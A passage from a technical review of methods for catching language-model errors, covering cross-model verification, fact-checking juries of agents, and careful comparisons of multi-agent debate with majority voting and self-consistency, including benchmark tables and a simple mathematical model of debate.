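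cross-distance = 1 − average score between the model's answers and the verifier model's

One of their examples shows why the second number matters. Llama 3 70B, asked who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)", answered Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea, the correct answer, once. The nine matching answers fill 81 of the matrix's 100 cells with scores near 1, and the Chris Rea answer matches itself in one more. The average is about 0.82, so the self-distance should be about 0.18, close to the reported 0.183, which makes the model look confident.

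Mixtral, the verifier model, answered "Chris Rea" all ten times. Only one of Llama's answers matched, which gives about ten high scores out of 100 and a cross-distance of about 0.90 (the reported value is 0.922). The two models disagree almost completely, even though each is consistent with itself.

### The limit of self-consistency

Researchers have proposed many formulas for predicting from the self-entailment matrix whether an answer is wrong, including the semantic entropy of Farquhar and colleagues. To find out whether a better formula could exist, Xue and colleagues trained a neural network to make the same prediction from the matrix. Unlike the formulas, the network learned from examples that GPT-4 had labelled right or wrong, so its performance approximates the best that any formula could achieve.

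In tests with three models on two question sets, the best existing formula came close to the network every time. This suggests that better ways of comparing repeated answers to one question would add little. This is an estimate, since another network might extract more information from the same matrix. It also doesn't cover changes to the question, such as rewording, which Xue and colleagues mention as a possible addition.

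The network performed clearly better when it also received the cross-model scores. On TriviaQA, it improved even when the verifier was weaker than the model being tested, Llama 3 70B. A weaker model can still be right about some facts that a stronger one gets wrong, as with the Chris Rea song. A weighted average of the two distances came close to the new limit, so users don't need to train a network, but they need some labelled questions to choose the weight.

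With Llama 3 70B as the verifier model, AUROC rose by about 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and by 0.07 on Natural Questions.

### Calling the second model only when unsure

A large verifier model can cost more than the model it checks. Xue and colleagues give the example of a 70-billion-parameter model checking a 7-billion-parameter one, which adds ten times the original computation. Their two-stage method calls the verifier model only when the self-distance is neither low nor high. It uses three thresholds, t1, t* and t2:

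1. Sample ten answers from the model under test and compute the self-distance.
2. If it is below t1, accept the answer. If it is above t*, flag the answer as a probable error.
3. If it lies between the two, sample ten answers from the verifier model and compute the cross-distance. Accept the answer if this is below t2, and flag it otherwise.

Suppose t1 is 0.2, t* is 0.7 and t2 is 0.5, and a model's answers to a question have a self-distance of 0.4. This is in the uncertain band between t1 and t*, so the software calls the verifier model. The cross-distance is 0.9, which is above t2, so the software flags the answer. If the verifier model had mostly agreed, with a cross-distance of 0.3, the software would have accepted the answer.

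With the same thresholds, the software would accept the answer Elkie Brooks. The self-distance of 0.183 is below 0.2, so the method never calls Mixtral, whose answers would have exposed the error. Any first stage that accepts consistent answers can miss errors that a model repeats, which is where a second model is most needed. Lowering t1 sends more of these errors to the verifier model but saves fewer calls to it.

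Those savings are modest. With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, keeping 95% of the improvement in AUROC still required calling it for 86.5% of questions on SQuAD, 78.5% on TriviaQA and 72.0% on Natural Questions. In the example of the 70-billion-parameter verifier, calling it for 72% of questions would still add about seven times the original computation. Keeping only 70% of the improvement reduces the calls to between 39.5% and 48.5% of questions.

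With a verifier model weaker than the model under test, detection was best when the verifier checked an intermediate number of answers and worse when it checked all of them. Setting the thresholds requires questions with known answers. Xue and colleagues used 400 and found that thresholds chosen on one set of questions worked nearly as well on new questions from the same source.

### Reading an answer instead of writing one

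*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) describes an alternative to sampling ten answers from each model. The verifier model reads the first model's answer and computes the probability of each token. In the paper's example, the first model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, instead of 1941. The verifier assigns the token "1942" a low probability, which counts as a warning.

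The main measure is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the verifier model assigns to the answer's tokens. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, it is 1 / √0.72, or about 1.2. If the second probability falls to 0.01, perplexity rises to about 10.5. The check takes little compute because the verifier generates no text, but the user needs its token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. The user needs only the answer from the model under test, not access to its internals.

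Gorbett and Jana tested seven open models with at most eight billion parameters. On MMLU, the verifier model's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. They also compared it with other checks, for pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five points:

| Check | MMLU | TriviaQA with source text | TriviaQA without | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
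| Ask the verifier model whether the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Verifier model's perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Compare with the verifier model's own answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers from the first model | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Asking the verifier model for a yes-or-no judgement was close to useless on three of the four tests. Having it answer the question and comparing the two answers worked better than perplexity on all four, most of all on GSM8K's maths problems. Small models may be unusually poor judges, but someone who can get one full answer from a second model should ask it the original question without showing it the first answer.

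Checking with a second model isn't always better than using the first model alone. On TriviaQA without source text, ten answers from the first model were a slightly better warning of errors than one answer from the second, though they took more computation.

Perplexity can also mislead because the verifier model may assign a low probability to a correct answer that it would have worded differently. Gorbett and Jana therefore also measured how uncertain the verifier model was at each position, regardless of which token came next. This worked better than perplexity on TriviaQA with source text (0.759) but worse on MMLU (0.628).

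### Checking a long answer claim by claim

These checks suit questions with short answers. A longer text may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, and two correct pages on the same subject may have few facts in common. The usual solution is to split the text into atomic claims, each containing one checkable fact, and check them separately.

*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of agents to check a text. One agent, the clerk, splits the text into claims and leaves out opinions and advice. Three others, the jury, take turns to judge each claim true or false and explain why, over two rounds. Each juror has a role, such as critic, scientist or news author, and can search Google before speaking. A final agent, the judge, takes the majority verdict. The agents don't revise the text.

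Ning and colleagues compared this with two earlier checkers, SAFE and FIRE, which also search the web but rely on a single model. They ran every method on GPT-4o mini and scored it on claims that people had already labelled. The table gives F1 for finding false claims, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Test set | False claims | SAFE | FIRE | MAD-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-Bench | 159 of 631 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
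| FacToolQA | 56 of 233 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| BingCheck | 42 of 142 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| FELM-WK | 85 of 184 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| FactEval-CN (Chinese) | 55 of 125 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The jury had a clear lead on FELM-WK, small leads on BingCheck and FactEval-CN, and a tie on FacToolQA. It scored below SAFE on Factcheck-Bench, the largest set. With the stronger GPT-4o, the same version of the jury scored below SAFE on the first two sets, by 0.10 and 0.05, and above the better single checker on the other three by only 0.03 or 0.04. The evidence that a jury is better than one good checker is mixed, and the jury's advantage on FELM-WK mostly disappeared with the better model.

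Removing the search tool lowered F1 for false claims more than removing the second round of discussion did. On BingCheck, F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.57 without search and to 0.64 without the second round. On FacToolQA, it fell from 0.67 to 0.48 without search and to 0.61 without the second round. Giving all the jurors the same role lowered it by only 0.01 on either dataset.

On BingCheck, the jury caught about 32 of the 42 false claims with the second round, compared with 30 without it, and wrongly rejected 14 of the 100 true claims instead of 22. Most of the benefit was in clearing true claims. However, the second round doubled the number of juror statements, and Ning and colleagues did not compare it with a vote among six jurors who each speak once.

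Another version ended the discussion if the jurors agreed after one round. According to the error analysis, it did worse mainly because the jurors agreed early on wrong verdicts and had no chance to revisit them. A jury of three different models did slightly worse than three copies of GPT-4o mini, because the jurors misled one another more often.

Longer texts take more computation to check. A text with 20 claims requires 20 × 3 × 2 = 120 juror statements, in addition to the searches. A simple count of errors can also hide how serious they are. Asked for China's largest ethnic minority, one model correctly named the Zhuang but understated their population, while another named the Han, who are the majority. Each answer contained one false claim, but only the second got the question wrong. Ning and colleagues therefore give more weight to claims that several strong models include in their own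 answers. These weighted scores had a correlation of 0.70 with human ratings.

### What disagreement leaves open

Because disagreement doesn't identify which model is wrong, siding with the verifier model can make the answers worse. Suppose the model under test is right 80% of the time and the verifier model 70%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. There are then four possible outcomes:

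| Model under test | Verifier model | Share of questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56% | Agree |
| Right | Wrong | 24% | Disagree |
| Wrong | Right | 14% | Disagree |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6% | Disagree |

The models disagree on 44% of questions, and the model under test is right in 55% of those cases. Disagreement is still an informative warning, since 45% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 20% of all answers. But replacing every flagged answer with the verifier's would lower accuracy from 80% to 70%.

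In this example every agreed answer is right, but real models share some misconceptions, and the check misses those. Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that agreement only weakly predicts correctness and that GPT and Claude models share some of their confident errors. In one of Gorbett and Jana's tests, Qwen2.5 7B checked Mistral 7B's answers on TriviaQA. Qwen's perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.847 on the same questions. Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to similar gaps in the two models' knowledge.

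Checks that use only one model are even less able to detect an error when the model repeats it. *Too Consistent to Detect* tested semantic entropy with four models and two question sets. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on errors that a model repeated every time, so it was at best barely useful for detecting repeated errors.

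The researchers recovered part of this loss by using a second model's hidden states, the numbers it computes as it reads. They had this verifier model read each answer and trained a small classifier on those states. Adding this classifier to a similar one for the first model raised AUROC on repeated errors by 0.05 to 0.10, even on a question set that the classifiers had not trained on. The method needs labelled examples and access to the internals of both models, so it doesn't work on closed commercial systems.

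Evidence from outside the models can help far more. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked Llama 3.1 8B to choose. Its errors were often confident, and three detectors based on its own uncertainty scored only 0.528 to 0.580, while a checking model that had the scientists' full profiles scored 0.987. The comparison is unequal because the profiles contained the deciding facts, but it shows that errors that are very hard to detect from a model's own answers can be easy to find with a reliable source.

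## Testing whether discussion adds anything to a vote

A debate can beat a single agent even if the discussion contributes nothing. Perhaps the debaters reasoned step by step and the single agent didn't, or the final vote removed scattered errors, or each agent benefited from a second attempt. To find out what the discussion added, a tester has to try each of these separately on the same questions.

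### The comparisons a fair test needs

Take a debate in which three agents give initial answers and then revise them twice, for a total of nine calls. A fair test compares six methods:

| Method | Calls | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| One agent answering directly | 1 | The starting point |
| One agent reasoning step by step | 1 | The effect of the prompt |
| Majority vote on the debate's initial answers | 3 | The effect of combining those answers |
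| Self-consistency | 9 | What the same number of calls achieves without discussion |
| Reflection control | 9 | The effect of revising without seeing anyone else's answer |
| Debate | 9 | All of these effects plus discussion |

In the reflection control, agents revise their answers for as many rounds as in the debate, but each sees only its own earlier answers, and a vote decides the final answer. Subtracting the control's score from the debate's score gives the effect of reading other agents' answers. Subtracting the score of a vote on the initial answers from the debate's score gives the total effect of the later rounds. This second comparison is the least noisy because both methods start from the same answers. Comparing debate with self-consistency is more useful in practice, because it shows whether using the extra calls to draw more samples would have worked better.

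All six methods should use the same model and the same software to extract the answers, and all except the direct answer should use the same step-by-step prompt.

A debate uses more computation than separate samples with the same number of calls, because debaters also read earlier answers. Suppose a question takes 100 tokens and an answer 300. Nine separate samples read 900 tokens and write 2,700, for a total of 3,600. The debate also writes 2,700, but each of its six revisions reads the question and three earlier answers, which is 1,000 tokens. With the 300 tokens read for the initial answers, the total is 9,000, enough for 22 separate samples. A careful test therefore reports both calls and tokens, or runs self-consistency twice, once matching the debate's calls and once matching its tokens.

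The final scores also conceal how many answers changed. In this invented example, a debate improves on the vote by two percentage points over 1,000 questions:

| | Debate right | Debate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on initial answers right | 660 | 40 |
| Vote on initial answers wrong | 60 | 240 |

The discussion corrected 60 wrong answers and changed 40 correct answers to wrong ones. If it were equally likely to help or harm, the two counts would typically differ by about the square root of their total, which is 10 here. The actual difference of 20 is fairly good evidence of a small gain. With 100 questions and the same rates, the counts would be 6 and 4, a difference that chance could easily produce.

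The table should count changes in the group's answer. If two of three agents start out right and the third adopts their answer, the agents' average accuracy rises from 67% to 100%, but the majority answer stays the same.

### Five agents on seven benchmarks

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, NeurIPS 2025) compared debates between five agents with a majority vote on five initial answers. The main tests used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three kinds of debate. Decentralised debate is Du and colleagues' method. In sparse debate, agents read only some of the answers, and in centralised debate, one agent combines the answers.

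In Choi and colleagues' tests, the vote beat the best debate on both models. On Qwen, a single agent averaged 72.05%, the best debate 73.77% and the vote 76.91%. On Llama, the averages were 62.03%, 69.90% and 72.42%. The vote used five calls per question, while the best debates used 15 because they added two rounds of exchange after the initial answers. Longer debates did worse. On Qwen, the decentralised debate fell to 71.12% after three rounds and 70.50% after five, both below a single agent.

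The averages depend heavily on the two maths sets. This table compares the two-round decentralised debate with the vote, in percent:

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen debate | Qwen vote | Llama debate | Llama vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| MMLU professional medicine | 272 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| MMLU formal logic | 126 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
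| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 300 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 300 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF (choosing the better of two replies) | 300 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average of all seven | | 73.8 | 76.9 | 69.3 | 72.4 |
| Average without the maths sets | | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.7 | 66.1 |

Without arithmetic and GSM8K, debate got 16 more questions right than the vote did on Qwen and 21 fewer on Llama, out of 1,298. Even the lead on Qwen is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the same debate 52.4% on formal logic instead of 55.6%, which would reduce the lead to 12 questions. The scores on HH-RLHF are close to the 50% that guessing would produce, so that set provides little evidence about either method.

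The paper's main claim, that voting accounts for most of the gain usually credited to debate, still holds after this recalculation. On the five sets that remain without the maths, a single Qwen agent averages 67.2%. Voting raises that by 1.9 points and debate by 3.2. On Llama, voting raises the average more than debate does, so the stronger claim that voting beats debate holds on only one of the two models. A user with factual questions should expect the two methods to score about the same.

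There are also reasons to doubt the maths results. Single Qwen agents got 81.4% of the sums right, while the debaters averaged 54.0%, apparently after just one exchange. On GSM8K, a single Qwen2.5-32B agent scored 75.7%, while the 7B model from the same family scored 87.1%. The larger model should not be that much worse at grade-school maths. Choi and colleagues limited each response to 512 tokens and asked for the final answer at the very end, so some agents may have run out of space before giving it.

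Their own results show that the way answers are extracted can change whether debate or voting scores higher. When they scored GSM8K with software from Du and colleagues' earlier work, debate got 75.3% and voting got 67.0%. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format and scored that instead, debate got 88.7% and voting got 94.0%. Some of the older results in debate's favour may therefore reflect answers that the software failed to recognise.

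Three further checks gave similar results. With three GPT-4 agents, scores after one exchange were within one point of the vote on all four benchmarks tested. With Qwen2.5-32B, the best debates matched the vote on HellaSwag and nearly matched it on GSM8K. When the agents were given professions such as doctor or programmer, the best debate scored higher than the vote on professional medicine (84.2% vs. 82.4%) but lower on GSM8K (89.0% vs. 93.7%). Choi and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of debate, discussion does not change an agent's expected accuracy.

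### The effect of step-by-step prompting

Zhang and colleagues compared more methods and tasks. They ran five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1), giving 36 settings for each method. Counting only statistically significant differences, no method beat a single agent reasoning step by step in more than 20% of the settings. Liang and colleagues' method, which uses opposed sides and a judge, did not beat it in any. Raising the number of agents from three to nine, or the number of rounds from two to four, seldom changed the outcome.

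On MMLU with GPT-4o mini, self-consistency scored 82.1% and Du and colleagues' debate 74.7%. This looks like a heavy defeat for debate, but much of it comes from the prompt. Following the published code, Zhang and colleagues had the debaters answer without being told to reason step by step, while every self-consistency sample had that instruction. In an appendix, they added it to the debate. The last column averages the seven benchmarks that don't involve programming, since self-consistency can't be used where many different programs are correct:

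| Method, on GPT-4o mini | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent answering directly | 65.3 | 58.1 | 79.5 | 91.1 | 74.0 |
| One agent, step by step | 80.7 | 62.8 | 82.9 | 93.6 | 79.0 |
| Self-consistency | 82.1 | 66.3 | 83.8 | 95.7 | 80.4 |
| Debate | 74.7 | 62.8 | 80.7 | 94.9 | 77.7 |
| Debate, step by step | 84.1 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 | 80.5 |

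With the same instruction, debate beats self-consistency by two points on MMLU. It trails on five of the seven benchmarks, mostly by less than a point, and the averages are practically equal. On this model, then, the two methods tie, but debate uses more tokens. The count of wins over 36 settings is also unfair to ChatEval and to Du and colleagues' method, but the other three methods already included step-by-step reasoning and did no better.

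The table also shows how earlier papers could report steady gains. On GPT-4o mini, the five methods won 34 of 45 comparisons with a single agent that answered directly. A researcher who made only that comparison would have concluded that debate works, even though adding one sentence to the prompt helped more than the original debate did.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often each method changed the single agent's direct answer. Three methods, including the one with opposed sides, corrected many wrong answers but also changed many right ones to wrong. Du and colleagues' method did less of both. These counts therefore mix the effects of the prompt, the vote and the discussion. Counting changes from the vote on the initial answers would have isolated the effect of the discussion.

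### Tuning the debate

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, had already reported that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency. They tested GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions, three of them medical, and tried several settings for each method. On the medical exam questions in MedQA, the best version of Du and colleagues' debate scored 64%, compared with 60% for self-consistency. On the clinical questions in MMLU, debate scored 73% and self-consistency 78%. No method did best on every set, but the most consistent was Medprompt, which shows the model worked examples, varies how it presents the question and takes a vote without any debate.

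Picking the best of several settings after seeing the scores inflates every method's result, especially for methods with more settings. Smit and colleagues therefore also chose each method's settings using other question sets of the same kind. With settings chosen this way, self-consistency and Medprompt scored highest on the medical sets. On the non-medical sets, a single agent outscored every other method except self-consistency and the debate with opposed sides.

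They then changed one line of the opposed-sides debate to tell the second agent what percentage of the time it "should agree with the other agents". On 376 medical exam questions, asking for high agreement raised accuracy by about 15 points. Asking for 90% agreement took the debate from worst to best among the methods tested on the full MedQA set. On Liang and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, less agreement worked better, as one would expect if disagreement helps mainly when the first answer is usually wrong.

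The result shows that poor tuning can make debate look worse than it is. But Smit and colleagues describe the 376 questions as a subset of MedQA, so they may have chosen the setting partly on questions they later used for the test. The same setting worked well with GPT-4 but not with Mixtral 8x7B. In a fair test, researchers would choose the agreement level, the prompts and the number of rounds on separate questions, and would tune the simpler methods just as much.

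Researchers still seldom compare debate designs systematically. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that most used the same design by convention, with every agent reading every answer in full and a vote at the end.

### Newer and reasoning models

The largest of the recent tests is by Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They ran 23 open models, including reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Debates between three copies of a model made nine calls, and so did the self-consistency control. The scores below are averages over all the models, in percent. For the biographies, they give the share of checkable claims that a reference article supported:

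| Test | One agent | Debate | Self-consistency, nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| GPQA | 49.1 | 54.3 | 54.9 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on most of these tests, but self-consistency did as well or better. On questions with a fixed answer, debate and self-consistency differed clearly only on CommonsenseQA, where self-consistency scored 2.3 points higher. Debate produced about as much text as the control, but it used 3.4 times as many tokens when the text the agents read is included, and it took 1.6 times as long.

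Discussion corrected more mistakes than it introduced, with individual agents changing from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. In ten groups of three different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% for a vote on the initial answers to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed level through three more. But that vote used only three answers, and so fewer model calls than the debate. In a larger set of 80 such groups, a vote on nine separate answers from the same models scored 89.4%, slightly higher than the 88.4% for a debate that also used nine calls.

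In most of their tests, Choi and colleagues found that discussion did not improve on the initial vote. One possible reason is that they used five agents, which may tie less often than three. Three agents often give three different answers to a hard question, and discussion can then break the tie.

Technical faults can decide the result when reasoning models debate. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and some debate transcripts were so long that they left no room for a reply. Agents running on five reasoning models then returned empty answers, which the software marked wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed self-consistency by 1.84 points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 when Ferreira and colleagues gave the models more room. The same correction raised one model's GPQA score from 24% to 82%.

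Another fault favored debate instead. Some models were limited to 4,096 tokens per answer rather than the intended 40,960. On GPQA, separate samples ran out of tokens mid-reasoning, while agents in later debate rounds could use the others' answers and finish sooner. Debate led by 3.2 points until Ferreira and colleagues raised the limit, and then trailed by 0.6. A test on reasoning models should therefore report how many answers each method left empty or unfinished.

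The results for individual models suggest that such faults may remain. On GSM8K, the three Qwen3.5 models, which are among the newest in the test, scored 97% or 98% with debate, 93% to 96% with a single agent, and 90% to 94% with self-consistency. A vote over nine samples should rarely do worse than one sample on such easy questions, so debate's lead over self-consistency may be misleading. On CommonsenseQA, self-consistency beat debate by five and six points with two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

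### Revising without discussion

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) included a reflection control, which neither Choi and colleagues nor Ferreira and colleagues ran. Ten copies of a model each answered once and revised twice. In the debate, every agent read the other nine agents' answers. In the control, each agent received the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer.

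The experiments tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on maths problems with unusually large numbers and on difficult science and logic questions from MMLU. The debates used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as the reflection control and were never more accurate. Du and colleagues, by contrast, had found that agents revising alone scored several points lower than agents that debated.

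Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran a third condition in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. If unrelated text changes as many answers as relevant text does, the changes probably come from the extra reading rather than the other agents' arguments. They note that this control is imperfect because correct arithmetic on another problem may still be a useful example.

Bertalanič and Fortuna probably weakened the debate by shortening each agent's reasoning to about 140 tokens, to save space, before showing it to the others. In Du and colleagues' experiment, debate lost its advantage on MMLU when agents could see only each other's final answers. Shortening the reasoning may remove some of that advantage too, especially on long calculations, where the missing part could contain the mistake. The two smaller samples, of 100 questions per benchmark, also have a margin of error of nearly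 ten points.

### Results in debate's favour

Some recent tests favour debate. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that Du and colleagues' method beat a single agent on most of its datasets, whether the single agent answered directly or step by step. Debate between opposing sides often did worse than a single agent. Step-by-step prompting therefore can't explain all of the gain from Du and colleagues' method, but voting among several answers still could.

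*Remember and Reweight* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, between a nine-call debate (three agents over three rounds) and nine-sample self-consistency. The debate, which also used confidence estimates and a memory of past experience, had higher average accuracy on all three models tested. Self-consistency had improved steadily from three samples to six to nine, so the control was not artificially weak. But it had no memory to draw on, so the debate's advantage may come from the memory rather than the discussion. Giving the same memory to separate agents and taking a vote would show which is responsible.

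In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate did slightly better than voting on average, with wins on many questions mostly offset by losses on others. If someone could predict which questions debate would win, debating only those questions would help more than the average suggests.

The largest reported gain is in *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026). The study paired two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered, and the other looked for flaws in its reasoning. If they disagreed, they argued for up to two more turns. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 84.16% to 89.41% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.03% to 87.45%. The gains were largest on the hardest questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. When the models disagreed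 at first, debate corrected far more answers than it made wrong.

Vamosi and Forkert did not run a vote, and two agents that disagree have no majority. As a rough baseline, if both models answered separately and a coin toss settled every disagreement, their accuracy would be the average of the two, or 81.1%. The debate did much better than that, and better than Qwen3 alone. However, Qwen3 might also have improved with a few more samples or a request to check its own work. The debates made two to four calls per question, so reasonable controls would be self-consistency with four samples from Qwen3, and reflection. Until someone runs them, this is good evidence that two reasoning models can correct each other on formal problems, but it doesn't show that discussion was the most efficient way to get the gain.

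In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents for being informative and truthful instead of for winning or agreeing. Their method beat earlier debate methods at tasks such as finding errors. That makes it a stronger candidate for a fair test, but other debate methods are easier to beat than a vote.

None of these tests uses a leading commercial model of 2026. Ferreira and colleagues chose smaller models partly because the strongest ones get nearly everything right on standard benchmarks, leaving debate little to improve. Harder questions would leave more errors for debate to correct.

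### The shortage of open-ended factual questions

Most of these tests also use questions that are easy to score. Zhang and colleagues' nine benchmarks are five multiple-choice sets, two maths sets and two programming sets. Bertalanič and Fortuna used maths and multiple choice, and Vamosi and Forkert used yes-or-no questions. A person who asks a chatbot when a treaty was signed gives it no options to choose from. Wrong answers may then differ more from one another, which helps the right answer win a vote, or every answer may be wrong, and a vote can't help.

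Choi and colleagues tried one open-ended task, summarising 30 news articles, and the scores barely changed over three rounds of debate. But the scores were based on how many words and phrases a summary shared with a reference text, which is a poor measure of factual accuracy. Choi and colleagues also compared the debates with the best single agent, because they had no simple way to take a vote.

The biography task in Ferreira and colleagues' test, which involved writing about 40 computer scientists, comes closest to ordinary factual use. Three language models judged each claim against a reference article. Debate improved accuracy by only one point over a single agent, while the nine-sample control scored nine points higher than debate.

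That lead is hard to interpret. The control pooled the claims from nine separate biographies and scored them together, without a vote to remove claims that only one draft made, so the scored text was not one a user would receive. Ferreira and colleagues attribute part of the control's advantage to this pooling, since one unusual draft affects the score less when it is one of nine. The judges also disagreed often, and the score doesn't count omissions, as in Du and colleagues' test.

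A better control would combine the nine drafts into one biography containing only the claims that most of them support. For short factual questions, the software could group answers by meaning and choose the largest group. Researchers could then compare either result with a debate that uses the same number of model calls, counting true and false claims separately so that omitting claims would not be mistaken for accuracy.

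## Why discussion often leaves accuracy unchanged, and what can shift it

Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model of debate to explain why discussion improved so little on voting alone in their tests. The agents in this model only count answers, without weighing each other's arguments.

### Agents that count

Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, which is also the probability that the agent gives that answer. An agent with weight 2 on the right answer and 1 on a wrong one is right two-thirds of the time. After reading the group's answers, each agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

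Choi and colleagues prove one theorem about voting and one about discussion. The voting theorem covers identical agents that haven't yet seen each other's answers. If each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other, even by a small margin, a large enough vote will almost certainly pick it. With K possible answers and a lead in probability of Δ over the runner-up, the guarantee applies to votes of more than K/Δ² agents. For two answers with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, that means more than 18 agents, and with 100 agents the vote is right at least 84% of the time. A second version covers small groups, but its guarantee is weak. For three agents with the same probabilities, it guarantees that the vote is right at least 15% of the time, while the true figure is 74%.

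According to the theorem about discussion, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round, given everything that has happened so far, equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example. An agent's belief can move a long way in one debate, but the rises and falls cancel out on average.

This happens because identical agents start with identical beliefs. If each is right with probability p, a share p of the answers that an agent reads should be right. An agent with total weight W that reads n answers then has an expected new belief of

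(W × p + n × p) / (W + n) = p

The theorem requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another, and also when each agent reads only its own earlier answers, as in a reflection control. The condition can fail when agents read only some of the others. Suppose four identical agents form a ring, and each starts with weight 1 on the right answer and 1 on a wrong one. If only one agent answers correctly, then after the exchange the agent opposite it has a belief of 1/5 in the right answer, and the other three have 2/5. In the next round, the opposite agent's belief should rise and its neighbours' should fall. The ring's average belief still stays constant in expectation, because every agent's answer has the same number of readers.

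### How discussion can weaken a vote

A constant average belief doesn't mean that the group's vote stays equally accurate. The following invented example has three identical agents and two possible answers, with starting weights of 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one. The last column gives the accuracy of a vote taken after one exchange:

| Agents right at first | Chance | Each agent's new belief | Vote after the exchange |
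|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/27 | 5/6 | 92.6% |
| 2 | 12/27 | 4/6 | 74.1% |
| 1 | 6/27 | 3/6 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 1/27 | 2/6 | 25.9% |
| Average | | 2/3 | 72.4% |

After the discussion, the average belief is still 2/3, but the vote is right 72.4% of the time, down from 74.1%. Another exchange lowers this to 71.8%.

A vote works by cancelling out the agents' separate mistakes. Once the agents have all read the same three answers, their next answers tend to be right or wrong together, because a lucky or unlucky set of answers affects them all. An unlucky set also hurts the vote more than a lucky one helps it. The vote's accuracy rises by 18.5 percentage points when belief in the correct answer goes from 4/6 to 5/6, but falls by 24.1 points when belief drops to 3/6.

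With the starting weights reversed, so that each agent is right only a third of the time, discussion raises the vote's accuracy slightly, from 25.9% to 27.6%. Discussion in this model therefore undoes part of the vote's effect, whether that effect is to raise or lower accuracy. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, credit Choi and colleagues with proving that debate can't beat a majority vote in expectation. However, the theorem concerns only the belief of a single agent, and in the reversed example debate does beat the vote.

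### Do real agents behave this way?

Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds and describe the results as essentially flat. That description fits Qwen2.5-7B on four of the seven benchmarks, including professional medicine, where accuracy stayed at 80.2%. But on formal logic, accuracy fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%, and on GSM8K it fell from 77.4% to 72.9%. Falls this large suggest that discussion did harm on those questions.

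They also ran a more direct test on formal logic, using sparse debates. They took the agents' answers at a given point and ran the next exchange five times from there. In six comparisons, covering two models and three rounds, the average accuracy after the exchange stayed within 2.3 points of the accuracy before it.

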